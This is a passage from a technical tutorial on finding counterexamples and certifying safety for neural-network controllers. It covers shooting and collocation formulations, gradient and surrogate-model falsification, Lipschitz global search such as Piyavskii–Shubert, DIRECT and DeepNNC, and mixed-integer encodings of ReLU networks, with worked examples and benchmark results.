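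*Multiple shooting* cuts the horizon into segments and also makes the state at the start of each segment a variable. Constraints require each segment to end where the next one begins. With five-step segments, the growth factor of 1.5 produces an amplification of only 7.6 within each segment. The solver can leave gaps between segments at first and close them gradually, so the first guess can pass through the unsafe set even if no real trajectory is known to reach it.

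*Direct collocation* makes the state at every point of a time grid a variable and does without simulation. Equations between neighbouring points stand in for the dynamics, for example the trapezoidal rule

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\tfrac{h}{2}\,(F_k+F_{k+1}),$$

where $h$ is the time between grid points and $F_k$ is the rate of change at point $k$. For the cruise controller, a grid of 50 steps adds 300 variables and 300 equations. Each equation involves only two neighbouring states, so most entries in the solver's matrices are zero, which keeps the larger problem manageable.

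Neither format can restore an influence that the controller actually damps out. Unlike in single shooting, the states do not form a trajectory while gaps remain, and a collocation grid only approximates the motion between its points. The user therefore has to replay the initial state and disturbances in the simulator before calling the result a counterexample.

The extra freedom also lets the solver search states that no trajectory can reach. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) limits this by first running a reachability algorithm and adding its results as linear constraints on the states. On standard benchmarks that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, the constrained search was faster and found violations in more cases.

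### Two kinds of solver

*Sequential quadratic programming* (SQP) solves a simpler problem at each step. It approximates the constraints with linear functions and the objective with a quadratic, adding curvature to account for the bending of the constraints. The solution gives a step, which the solver shortens if the full step would lead to a worse point. The solver repeats this until the KKT conditions hold to within a tolerance. In the running example, the objective looks linear from $x=0.3$, so the solver steps to the bound at $x=1$ and passes over the spike. A solver that initially assumes a curvature of 1 would step to 0.8 and also miss the spike.

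An *interior-point method* stays away from the boundaries of the inequality constraints by adding a penalty to the objective that grows without limit near them, then weakening it in stages. With a penalty of $-\nu\log(1-x)$ for the bound at 1, the running example's objective outside the spike becomes $1-0.5x-\nu\log(1-x)$, whose minimum is at $x=1-2\nu$. This minimum is at 0.8 for $\nu=0.1$ and 0.98 for $\nu=0.01$, and it approaches 1 as $\nu$ goes to zero. These solvers often handle large numbers of constraints well, but they too stop at a KKT point.

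### Kinks, flat regions and changing critical times

ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist. A solver rarely lands exactly on a kink, and the larger problem is that the gradient on one side contains no information about the other. At $x=0.69$ the three ReLUs that form the spike are all off, so the gradient is the same as if the spike did not exist. At the true worst case, $x=0.71$, the slope of $x^+$ jumps from 100.5 to −99.5. The smooth KKT conditions do not apply there, and a solver that stops when the gradient is small may keep stepping back and forth across the kink.

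Smooth activation functions can instead become nearly flat. The slope of the common activation $\tanh(z)$ is $1-\tanh^2(z)$, which is 0.00018 at $z=5$. Two such neurons in a row multiply the gradient by about $3\times10^{-8}$. The controller's part of $A_t$ is then nearly zero, and the search continues as if the controller's output did not depend on its input.

The gradient also jumps at the kinks in a temporal-logic margin, where a different moment becomes critical. A common remedy replaces the minimum of $a_1,\dots,a_n$ with a smooth formula,

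$$\min(a_1,\dots,a_n)\approx-\frac1k\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-k a_i},$$

and treats the maximum similarly. The smooth minimum is too low by up to $(\log n)/k$, and the smooth maximum is too high by up to the same amount. In the trace from the previous section, where an error had to keep returning below 0.1, the true margin is 0.04. With $k=2$ the smoothed margin is −0.18, a false violation. With $k=100$ it is 0.029, but the corners are then almost as sharp as before.

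### Starting points

Suppose a search on the running example moves a fixed distance in the direction that raises $x^+$, and halves that distance whenever $x^+$ fails to rise. From $x=0.9$, it moves right until it meets the bound at $x=1$. This is a local maximum with $x^+=0.5$, which looks safe. From $x=0.3$ with steps of 0.005, the search reaches $x=0.71$ after 82 steps, where $x^+=1.355$ and no step in either direction raises it.

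The short steps are essential. In plain gradient ascent, each step is the slope times a constant. A constant of 0.01 also gives steps of 0.005 outside the spike, but at $x=0.705$ the slope is 100.5, so the next step would be 1.005. The search would then leave the spike and end at $x=1$.

*Multistart* runs the local search from many starting points and keeps the worst result. If a fraction $p$ of starting points lead to a failure, $N$ independent starts all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. With short steps, every start below 0.72 leads to the spike, so $p=0.72$ and five starts miss it only 0.2% of the time. If the solver's steps jump over the spike, at best only starts on the spike succeed, so $p$ is at most 0.02 and five starts miss at least 90% of the time. For random sampling without gradients, $p$ is 0.0071.

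Gradients therefore help to the extent that they widen the region from which the search can reach a failure. In a real system $p$ is unknown, so only an exact method can check that no input is worse than the one the local search found.

### The steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, computed gradients through closed loops with neural controllers. They worked in continuous time, where the backward recursion becomes the differential equation $\dot\lambda=-A(t)^{\top}\lambda$, and solved it backwards from the critical time.

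The method can compute $A$ and $B$ without the equations of the plant or the architecture of the network. Both systems are models in Simulink, a block-diagram simulator widely used in industry. A standard MATLAB command works through the diagram block by block, including the network's blocks, to compute $A$ and $B$ at chosen moments along a trajectory, and the method interpolates between those moments. For a recurrent network, the memory values become part of the state. The method requires smooth activation functions, which both networks have.

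Because the margin has kinks, the search instead minimises half the squared distance between the state at a critical time and a boundary point $z^*$. After each simulation, it finds the time and point that determined the margin, then changes the input signal to reduce this distance. It can change the signal at every instant instead of at a few control points. The step size increases after a successful step and decreases after a failed one.

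The first system has two state variables, a five-layer network and a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. One of the state variables must settle below 0.1 within 7 seconds of rising through zero. The local search started from no disturbance and found a violation with a margin of $-7.7\times10^{-7}$, so small that the violation might well disappear under a different simulator setting.

The second system is the steam condenser, on which every tool in the 2026 competition failed. The local search started from three constant inputs with margins of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.17, and each time it brought the margin below 0.0004 but never below zero. The substitute objective may be part of the reason. Its gradient is proportional to the distance from the boundary, so it shrinks towards zero as the search nears the boundary it has to cross.

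Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined the local search with a global one. The global search ran until 50 consecutive samples (for random sampling) or 30 (for simulated annealing) brought no improvement, and the gradient search continued from there. They ran each method 50 times, for up to 60 seconds per run.

| Method | Runs with a violation | Mean lowest margin | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
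| Random sampling | 0 | 0.0843 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 0.0503 | 600 |
| Random sampling + gradient | 50 | −0.0018 | 87.5 |
| Simulated annealing + gradient | 50 | −0.0016 | 62.3 |

The increase from no successes to 50 out of 50 is far larger than chance would explain. However, the violations are very small compared with the 0.5-wide band that the requirement allows for the pressure.

*ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) reports the same success in the competition, where annealing with the gradient search falsified the condenser in 50 of 50 trials with the free input format, after 62.2 simulations on average. That mean is so close to the original 62.3 that the entry probably restates the first experiment. A year later the organisers began replaying submitted inputs (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, 2021). One tool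 had a perfect score on the condenser in 2020, apparently with a single simulation per trial, and its score fell to zero on replay. The replay table has no condenser entry for either gradient method. Replay would have been a weak check of such shallow violations anyway, because the organisers allowed a numerical discrepancy of 0.05 on this benchmark, about 30 times the violations' average depth.

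The other gradient method was zlscheck, which automatically differentiates the closed loop's program code and restarts from a random input when it gets stuck. Its team rewrote the models by hand in another language, then checked each counterexample on the original Simulink model. It falsified the condenser requirement in all 50 trials, after 2.1 simulations on average, and the levitating magnet's basic requirement in the fixed format after 1.3. The magnet figure is hard to explain, because the search starts from a random input, and in later competitions a random input violated that requirement only about once in 277 tries. If these figures count only restarts and not the gradient steps between them, neither figure is comparable with the 62.2. On the F-16 benchmark, where a state machine directs the manoeuvres, zlscheck found no violation in 50 trials, while a gradient-free search found one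 in seven.

On the condenser, the shape of the input may matter as much as the gradient. In its successful trials, zlscheck could change the steam flow every 0.2 seconds. It never succeeded with the fixed format's 20 equal segments of 1.75 seconds. Ernst and colleagues list 48 successes in 50 trials for Breach, which uses no gradients, after its team restricted the input to regular pulses with adjustable timing. No tool reported a violation with the 20 segments in 2021 or in Khandait and colleagues' 2025 results. It is unknown whether one exists, and a local search cannot settle the question.

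### Optimal control on a fitted model

When no gradients are available, a search can fit a differentiable model to simulation data and use the gradients of the model. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) do this in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. Their method, FalConN, treats the controller and plant together as one unknown system and repeats five steps:

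1. Fit a *neural ODE*, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a small network, to all trajectories so far. The first trajectory comes from a random input that switches between the ends of its range.
2. Search for a short formula that reproduces the neural ODE, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines.
3. Write the search for the lowest margin as a trapezoidal collocation problem with smoothed minimum and maximum, and solve it with SNOPT, an SQP solver.
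4. Replay the resulting input on the original system.
5. Stop if it violates the requirement. Otherwise add the new trajectory to the data and start again.

Step 2 loses some accuracy but gives the solver a compact expression with exact derivatives. Optimising over the neural ODE directly would be much harder.

*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) introduces FReaK. Its linear equations come from a *Koopman model*, which adds new quantities to the state. For example, the system $x^+=0.9x$, $y^+=0.5y+x^2$ is nonlinear because of the square, but adding $q=x^2$ as a third variable gives the linear equations $x^+=0.9x$, $y^+=0.5y+q$ and $q^+=0.81q$. Most systems have no exact Koopman model with finitely many variables, so FReaK fits an approximate one. In the competition, it added at most 20 quantities.

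FReaK searches this model exactly, with a mixed-integer solver, whereas SNOPT finds only a local optimum. If the replay is safe, FReaK refits the model, as FalConN does. On the benchmarks of the 2022 competition, it needed fewer simulations than every participating tool in 16 of 19 cases. In *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) identify the exact search as the bottleneck, because solving time can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. They propose linear relaxations to reduce it.

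Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the levitating magnet, with ten trials per requirement and at most ten simulations per trial. The table gives the number of successful trials and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations. The FReaK figures come from the 2024 competition, which allowed many more simulations.

| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, free format | FReaK, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
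| NN | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (37.2) |
| β = 0.04 | 10 (2.4) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (534.0) |
| NNx | 6 (4.8) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (165.3) |

On NN, both fitted-model methods look far more efficient than random search. But the comparison is skewed in FalConN's favour, because its solver may change the reference position at every grid point (every 0.2 time units for NN with β = 0.04), while the competition's free format requires at least 3 time units between jumps. FalConN's counterexamples move the reference so often that the magnet never has time to settle. Hardly any controller could meet the requirement under such inputs, so these violations reveal little about this particular network.

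The NNx result is weaker, with four of the ten trials failing on a requirement that LLM-Falsifier violated with its first guess every time. Across the three requirements, another round was usually needed because SNOPT stopped without converging. Kötz and colleagues did not count violations that came from unconverged solutions, so their success rates are conservative. They set the smoothing constant to $k=2$, which can distort the maximum of even three values by up to 0.55, while the NN requirement allows an error of only 0.065 at a reference of 2. The replay catches any resulting false alarms. Simulation counts exclude the time spent fitting models and solving for inputs.

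Replaying catches a false alarm but cannot reveal a failure missing from the model. If all samples in the running example fall outside the spike, the model $x^+=0.5x$ fits them perfectly. Its worst case is $x=1$, the replay gives the predicted 0.5, and the new data point leaves the model unchanged. Even an exact solver would return $x=1$ in every round.

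## Global search using a Lipschitz constant

To rule out a spike between two samples, a search needs a limit on how fast the function can change. Such a limit is a *Lipschitz constant*, a number $L$ with

$$|G(x)-G(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all allowed } x \text{ and } y.$$

In the running example, let $G(x)$ be the next state $x^+$ from the initial state $x$. The lowest margin is then 1 minus the maximum of $G$. $G$ is steepest on the rising side of the spike, where its slope is 100.5, so $L=100.5$ is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant.

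### From samples to a bound on every state

We divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal cells and evaluate $G$ at the middle of each. The highest value is 0.8575, at $x=0.715$, so all 100 samples are safe. But a state can lie up to 0.005 from the nearest sample, and over that distance $G$ can rise by up to 0.5025. The samples therefore prove only that the maximum is at most 1.36, which does not settle whether every state is safe.

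With $N$ cells, the true maximum exceeds the highest sample by at most $L/(2N)$. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes $100.5/0.2=502.5$ cells, which rounds up to 503 evaluations. The highest value found is 1.282, which is a counterexample, and the upper bound is 1.382. The true maximum, 1.355, lies between them. If $L$ is valid, the upper bound holds for every state, whereas independent random samples give only probabilistic guarantees.

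### The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm

An even grid spends as many evaluations where $G$ is low as where it is high. Piyavskii and Shubert independently published a more economical search in 1972. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, analyse it for any number of variables. With one variable, it works as follows:

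1. Evaluate $G$ at both ends of the range.
2. Each sample $x_i$ limits $G$ everywhere else to at most $G(x_i)+L|x-x_i|$. Taking the lowest of these limits at every $x$ gives a sawtooth-shaped upper bound, with one peak between each pair of neighbouring samples.
3. Evaluate $G$ under the highest peak.
4. Stop if the highest remaining peak is within the chosen tolerance of the best value found. Otherwise return to step 3.

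Between neighbouring samples $a$ and $b$, the peak has height

$$\frac{G(a)+G(b)}{2}+\frac{L\,(b-a)}{2}.$$

In the running example, $G(0)=0$ and $G(1)=0.5$, so the first peak is 50.5 high, at $x\approx0.502$. Sampling there gives a value of only 0.25 and replaces the peak with two lower ones at about 25.4, halfway between 50.5 and 0.25. After 65 evaluations, the highest value found is 0.976, which is still safe, but the highest peaks, at 1.446, are over the spike. Two more evaluations find a value of 1.265 at $x=0.711$ and lower the highest peak to just above 1.355. The gap between them is then 0.09 and the search stops, after 67 evaluations instead of 503.

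The saving depends on the shape of the function. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, prove that certifying the maximum of a function of $n$ variables to within $e$ takes a number of evaluations roughly proportional to

$$\int \frac{dx}{(\max G-G(x)+e)^n}.$$

For the running example with $e=0.1$, this integral is about 0.87. For a constant function it is 10. A constant function is the easiest to maximise, since any point is a maximum, but the most expensive to certify, because a spike could hide anywhere. Apart from a logarithmic factor and constants, no method that must certify its answer can beat this number, even if it knows $G$ in advance and needs evaluations only for the proof. (The result assumes that $L$ is larger than the function's smallest valid constant, as it nearly always is in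 practice.)

With many variables, finding the highest peak is itself a hard geometric problem. Bachoc and colleagues therefore analyse a simpler variant that divides the space into boxes. The upper bound for each box is the function's value at the centre plus $L$ times the distance from the centre to the farthest point in the box. The method repeatedly splits the box with the highest bound.

### DIRECT: searching without a known constant

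DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", is a box-splitting search from 1993 that needs no Lipschitz constant. *The DIRECT algorithm* (Jones and Martins, 2020) explains how it chooses which boxes to split. Suppose the aim is to minimise the margin, and a box has margin $m$ at its centre and distance $d$ from its centre to a corner. If $K$ were a valid Lipschitz constant, the margin in the box could not fall below $m-Kd$. A small $K$ favours boxes with a low margin at the centre, and a large $K$ favours big, unexplored boxes. DIRECT selects every box that would have the lowest bound for some positive $K$, as long as that bound improves noticeably on the best margin so far. It then splits the selected boxes into thirds along their longest sides.

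In the running example, most of DIRECT's early samples go towards $x=1$. But it also keeps splitting large boxes elsewhere, and finds the failure at $x=0.7099$ in fewer than 100 evaluations.

Without $L$, DIRECT cannot provide the bound. Its samples eventually come arbitrarily close to every point, so for a continuous function it gets as close as desired to the minimum. But it cannot detect when it has done so, and it stops after a number of evaluations that the user sets. Bouttier and colleagues show that every method without information about $L$ has this limitation. Suppose such a method runs on a function that is zero everywhere, then stops and reports a maximum of zero. It has evaluated only finitely many points, so a tall, narrow spike could fit between them. If the function had that spike, the method would get the same values and report the same maximum, which would be wrong.

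DIRECT works best with up to about six variables. Jones and Martins report that the original version took 14,492 evaluations to get within 1% of the minimum of $1+x_1+\dots+x_5$, a function any downhill search minimises at once. A revised version that selects fewer boxes and splits them along one side at a time took 192. On a standard two-variable test function, the original version needed 51 evaluations, but adding a third variable with no effect on the function raised the number to 839.

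### The cost of more variables

With $n$ variables, each between 0 and 1, an even grid needs about

$$\left(\frac{L}{2e}\right)^n$$

evaluations for an accuracy of $e$, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one variable. If $L/2e=50$, four variables take $50^4$, or 6.25 million. The cruise controller's search has four variables, and at a thousand simulations per second this would take under two hours. Eight variables would take more than 1,200 years.

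Choosing the samples more cleverly cannot avoid this growth in the worst case. If the four-dimensional space is divided into $50^4$ equal cubes, a method that makes fewer than 6.25 million evaluations leaves at least one cube without a sample. Even if every evaluation returns zero, the function could rise to $L\times 0.01 = e$ in the middle of that cube without breaking the Lipschitz limit. The evaluations would be the same for a function that is zero everywhere, so the method cannot guarantee an error below $e$. The same argument works for any number of variables and applies to every method that uses only evaluations and $L$, but not to methods that also use the network's weights.

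Disturbances make the problem much worse, because each control step adds at least one variable. In the wheeled-vehicle benchmark, an error can take a new value at each of 50 steps, so even with only two cells per variable, the grid has $2^{50}$ points, or about $10^{15}$.

### How large the constant gets

A long horizon can also increase $L$ itself. If one step of the closed loop can double the distance between two states, 20 steps can multiply it by $2^{20}$, about a million. The product of the steps' constants is a valid constant for the whole horizon. It is often far too large, because a trajectory rarely meets the steepest part of the system at every step, but it can be exact. In the running example, some initial states on the rising side of the spike land on that side again, so the slope over two steps is $100.5^2$, or about 10,100.

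An easy way to bound the network's own Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its layers. This works because each layer's matrix stretches distances by at most its norm, and a ReLU never stretches them. In the running example, the hidden layer has norm 1, and the absolute values of the output weights (−0.5, 100, −200 and 100) add up to 400.5. The plant adds 1, which gives 401.5 for the closed loop, four times the true constant. The bound is this loose because it ignores how the three large weights partly cancel. An even grid based on it would need 2,008 evaluations instead of 503.

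The alternative is to estimate the constant from samples, by taking the steepest slope between any two of them and multiplying it by a safety factor $r>1$. Jones and Martins note that such methods are slow if $r$ is too high and may miss the optimum if it is too low. An estimate can be much smaller than a proven constant, but a guarantee based on it may fail if the estimate is below the true constant.

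### DeepNNC

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, apply Lipschitz optimisation to neural controllers. Their tool, DeepNNC, finds the smallest and largest value that each state variable can take at a chosen time, over all allowed initial states. It solves a separate optimisation problem for each bound, and each evaluation simulates the system from an initial state to the chosen time. DeepNNC therefore avoids the build-up of error in many other verification tools, which push a whole set of states forward step by step. In those tools, adding states the system can't reach at one step leads to more of them at the next. DeepNNC also needs no access to the network's weights or the plant's equations.

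The method requires the closed loop to have a Lipschitz constant, which Zhang and colleagues prove by unrolling the loop. Take two trajectories that are a distance $D$ apart at the start of a control step of length $\delta$. If $L_n$ is the network's constant, the two control actions differ by at most $L_nD$ and stay fixed during the step. Let $L_u$ and $L_x$ limit how strongly the plant's rate of change responds to the control and to the state. The difference in control then adds at most $L_uL_n\delta D$ to the distance, while the difference in state can make the distance grow exponentially. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about such growth, limits the distance at the end of the step to

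$$(1+L_uL_n\delta)\,e^{L_x\delta}\,D.$$

If the plant and network each have a finite Lipschitz constant, repeating this for every step gives a finite constant for the whole horizon, but it can be enormous. With invented but modest values of $L_u=L_x=1$, $L_n=10$ and $\delta=0.1$, the factor is 2.21 per step and about $10^{17}$ over 50 steps.

DeepNNC therefore estimates the constant. In its simpler version, the estimate is $r$ times the steepest slope between neighbouring samples. A local version gives each interval its own constant, which is $r$ times the largest of the slope across the interval, the slopes across the intervals on either side, and the steepest slope anywhere, scaled down by the interval's width relative to the widest one. The wider the interval, the more its constant depends on the global slope rather than nearby slopes. The search then proceeds as in the Piyavskii–Shubert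 algorithm, until the gap is small enough or it reaches an iteration limit.

For several variables, DeepNNC nests one-dimensional searches, so each evaluation in the outermost search requires a complete search over the remaining variables. If every one-dimensional search took 20 evaluations, a search over six variables would take 64 million.

The experiments covered six benchmarks, each with four controllers that used different activation functions. DeepNNC took between 0.42 and 3.69 seconds per controller. For four controllers with sigmoid activations, the table compares DeepNNC with two tools that approximate the closed loop by polynomials with error bounds. The areas are those of the computed reachable sets at a fixed time, except in the last column, which gives the area spanned by 1,000 simulations.

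| Benchmark | Time (s): DeepNNC | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN\* | Area: DeepNNC | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN\* | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 47 | 75 | 7.77 | 21 | 145 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 52 | 114 | 5.73 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 190 | 27 | 3.48 | 3.65 | 98 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 83 | 13,350 | 6.24 | 6.54 | 142 | 3.54 |

Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNNC is on average 768 times faster than ReachNN\*, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 37 times faster than Sherlock, a tool for ReLU networks. A single run of 13,350 seconds greatly raises the first average. The median speed-up across the 21 cases that ReachNN\* completed is about 120. DeepNNC's sets are also the smallest of the three, though on benchmarks 5 and 6 they are only 4% to 8% smaller than Verisig 2.0's.

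But the other tools do more computation, because they derive their error bounds from the equations, whereas DeepNNC assumes that its estimated constant is large enough. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that DeepNNC is sound even if the user interrupts it at any iteration, but the proof assumes that every interval's constant is valid. They justify this by arguing that the estimate approaches $r$ times the true constant as the samples fill the whole range. This limit does not guarantee a valid constant when the search stops after a few samples.

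The running example shows how the estimate can fail. With $r=2$, the slope between the samples at 0 and 1 is 0.5, so the estimated constant is 1. The upper bound between them peaks at 0.75, so the search would already declare the system safe. A third sample, at $x=0.75$, misses the spike and lowers the bound to 0.5625. The gap is then 0.0625 and the search stops, although the true maximum is 1.355. In the experiments, DeepNNC's computed sets contained all the simulated states, but 1,000 simulations can easily miss a narrow spike too.

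The validity of a counterexample does not depend on the Lipschitz constant, because replaying the simulation can confirm it. Zhang and colleagues used DeepNNC to analyse a simulated airplane with 12 state variables, six of which could start anywhere between 0 and 1. They narrowed each of these six ranges to between 0.9 and 1, which reduced the set of starting states to a millionth of its original volume, and found that the airplane still left its safe region within 2 seconds.

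### Certifying a network that imitates another controller

A covering argument can also guide the training of a controller. *Model predictive control* (MPC) chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next several steps, which can be too slow for small onboard computers. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to imitate an MPC controller. They design the MPC controller to tolerate any error in its control action up to $\epsilon$, then aim to prove that the network's error never exceeds $\epsilon$.

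Suppose the network's error is at most $\epsilon_D$ at every training point. Between a training point and a state at distance $\rho$, the MPC's action can change by at most $L_{MPC}\,\rho$ and the network's by at most $L_{NN}\,\rho$. The error at the new state is therefore at most $\epsilon_D+(L_{MPC}+L_{NN})\rho$. This stays within $\epsilon$ if every state has a training point within

$$\rho=\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon_D}{L_{MPC}+L_{NN}}.$$

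For a chemical reactor with four state variables, Alsmeier and colleagues chose $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\epsilon_D=0.01$, with Lipschitz constants of 3.1531 for the MPC and 3.5 for the network. These values give a radius of 0.0060. Covering the estimated set of workable states took 6,417,883 training points, each of which required solving an MPC problem. In tests from 100 new starting states, the network's largest error over 16,000 decisions was 0.00086, and it violated no constraints. It was about 35 times as fast as the MPC.

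The network's Lipschitz constant is proven, because the procedure shrinks the weights after each training step if the product of the layers' norms exceeds 3.5. The MPC's constant is estimated from slopes measured at 10,000 points, and the calculation uses it without a safety factor. However, the largest error on the training points was only 0.0014, compared with the allowed 0.01. With the smaller error, the bound would still hold if the MPC's true constant were as high as 4.59, about 45% above the estimate.

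Because these constants describe a single control decision, the number of training points does not grow exponentially with the horizon. The horizon does affect the design of the MPC, which must leave room for errors that build up over its predictions. The second example is a drone whose dynamics can stretch distances by a factor of 1.05 per step. Its allowance for error reaches 9.41 after 29 steps, which removes about 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted speed range.

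Even with correct constants, the certificate's proof requires each state to have a nearby training point in the same smooth region, because an MPC's action can change abruptly where different constraints take effect. These regions can have any shape, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that closely spaced training points alone do not ensure that the requirement is met.

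## Exact search in ReLU controllers by mixed-integer programming

A search that uses only samples and a Lipschitz constant needs exponentially more samples as the number of variables grows. Using the network's weights can avoid this. The network is linear for any one on-off pattern of its ReLUs, so if the plant is also linear, a linear program can find the worst case for that pattern. *Mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) extends the search to all patterns. A MILP has a linear objective and linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1 and record whether each neuron is off or on.

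### Encoding a network

Let $a$ be the input to a ReLU and $z=\max(a,0)$ its output. Suppose we know that $a$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$. With a binary variable $s$, four inequalities describe the ReLU:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le u\,s,\qquad z\le a-l\,(1-s).$$

If $s=0$, the third inequality forces $z$ to be 0, and the second then requires $a\le 0$. If $s=1$, the fourth gives $z\le a$, so $z=a$, and the first requires $a\ge 0$. In each case the remaining inequality has no effect, because $a$ is between $l$ and $u$. The encoding is therefore exact. If the bounds show that $a$ never changes sign, the neuron is always on or always off and needs no binary variable.

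To encode a whole network, we write these inequalities for every neuron, plus a linear equation that sets the neuron's input to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. A linear plant adds the equations $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, and a horizon of $T$ steps needs $T$ copies of the network. The cruise controller would need up to 5,000 binary variables, and the squared speed in the drag term has no exact linear encoding.

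The bounds $l$ and $u$ are called *big-M* constants because a simple option is to use one very large number $M$ for all of them. Any valid bounds give the same exact answer, but the choice of bounds greatly affects how long the solver takes.

### Why no method is always fast

Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that even simple questions about ReLU networks are NP-complete. A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula with $k$ clauses, such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$", all of which must hold. Let each variable be a number from 0 to 1, and build a network that does the following:

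- For each clause, it adds $\min(1,\ p+(1-q)+r)$, which is at most 1.
- For each variable, it subtracts $\min(p,1-p)$, which is zero only if the variable is exactly 0 or 1.

ReLUs can compute both terms, since $\min(1,y)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-y)$ and $\min(p,1-p)=p-\mathrm{ReLU}(2p-1)$. The output can reach $k$ only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A fast method for maximising any ReLU network would therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true, which no known algorithm does.

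This result concerns the hardest cases. Trained controllers can be much easier, partly because many on-off patterns never occur. In the running example, the three neurons that form the spike could in principle have eight patterns, but only four occur.

### How a solver searches

MILP solvers use branch and bound. To maximise a quantity, the solver works as follows:

1. Let every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, and solve the resulting linear program. Its optimum is an upper bound.
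2. Evaluate the input from that solution on the real network and plant. This gives a value that the system can actually reach.
3. If the bound is higher than the best value found, pick a neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron off and one with it on.
4. Treat each subproblem in the same way. Discard it if it has no solution or if its bound is no higher than the best value found.

When no subproblems remain, the best value found is the global optimum, up to the solver's numerical tolerances.

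In the running example, maximising $x^+$ gives the lowest margin. The initial state lies between 0 and 1, so the inputs to the three spike neurons range over $[-0.70,0.30]$, $[-0.71,0.29]$ and $[-0.72,0.28]$. When $s$ can take fractional values, the four inequalities allow a triangle. Its lower edges are the ReLU itself, and its upper edge is the straight line

$$z\le \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

For the first neuron this line is $0.30x$, and for the third it is $0.28x$. The second neuron has a negative weight, so the linear program makes its output as small as possible. The highest $x^+$ that the relaxation allows is therefore

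$$0.5x+100\,(0.30x+0.28x)-200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.71).$$

The first linear program has a maximum of 41.5 at $x=0.71$. This bound is tighter than the earlier one of 58.5, which treated the three neurons as independent. Evaluating the real system at $x=0.71$ gives 1.355. The linear program has already found the worst-case input, but the solver cannot yet rule out other inputs with values up to 41.5.

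Now split on the middle neuron, which switches at $x=0.71$, and recompute the bounds on each side:

- **Off** ($x\le 0.71$): the third neuron's input is at most −0.01, so it is always off. The first neuron's input is at most 0.01, so its upper line falls to $0.01x/0.71$. The highest possible $x^+$ is 1.355, at $x=0.71$.
- **On** ($x\ge 0.71$): the first neuron is always on. The third neuron's upper line becomes $0.28(x-0.71)/0.29$. The highest possible $x^+$ is again 1.355, at $x=0.71$.

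Both bounds equal the value already found, so the search ends after three linear programs with a proof that 1.355 is the maximum. The Piyavskii–Shubert search used 67 evaluations and still left a gap of 0.09.

Splitting on the first neuron instead leaves a bound of 2.29 on one side, and the solver needs five linear programs. Recomputing the bounds matters more than the choice of neuron. If the solver splits on the middle neuron but keeps the original bounds, both halves still have a bound of 41.5, and it has to split on all three neurons, which takes 13 linear programs. Starting with loose bounds is even worse. With $M=1000$ for every neuron, the first linear program allows $x^+$ to reach about 100,000.

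### Tightening the bounds

*Interval arithmetic* is the fastest way to bound a neuron's input. To get the upper bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the highest value of the corresponding input and each negative weight by the lowest. But it assumes that all the inputs can take their worst-case values at once, and the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps more information by bounding each neuron between two straight lines and carrying the resulting formulas forward. In the running example, the upper lines for the first and third neurons are the same as before. For the second neuron, any line $\alpha(x-0.71)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, which gives

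$$x^+\le 58.5x-200\,\alpha\,(x-0.71).$$

With $\alpha=0$ the bound over all states is 58.5. With $\alpha=0.2925$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 41.5, the same as the linear program's. CROWN chooses these slopes by a fixed rule, and α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient descent.

The most computationally intensive methods solve two optimisation problems for each neuron, one for its highest possible input and one for its lowest. These can be linear programs, which use the relaxation of all earlier layers, or full MILPs, which give the exact range.

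Bounds matter most over several steps, because the range of the next state becomes the input range for the next copy of the network. In the running example, the exact range of $x^+$ is 0 to 1.355, but interval arithmetic gives −58 to 58.5 and linear programs give −40.3 to 41.5.

### Gradient search with an exact check

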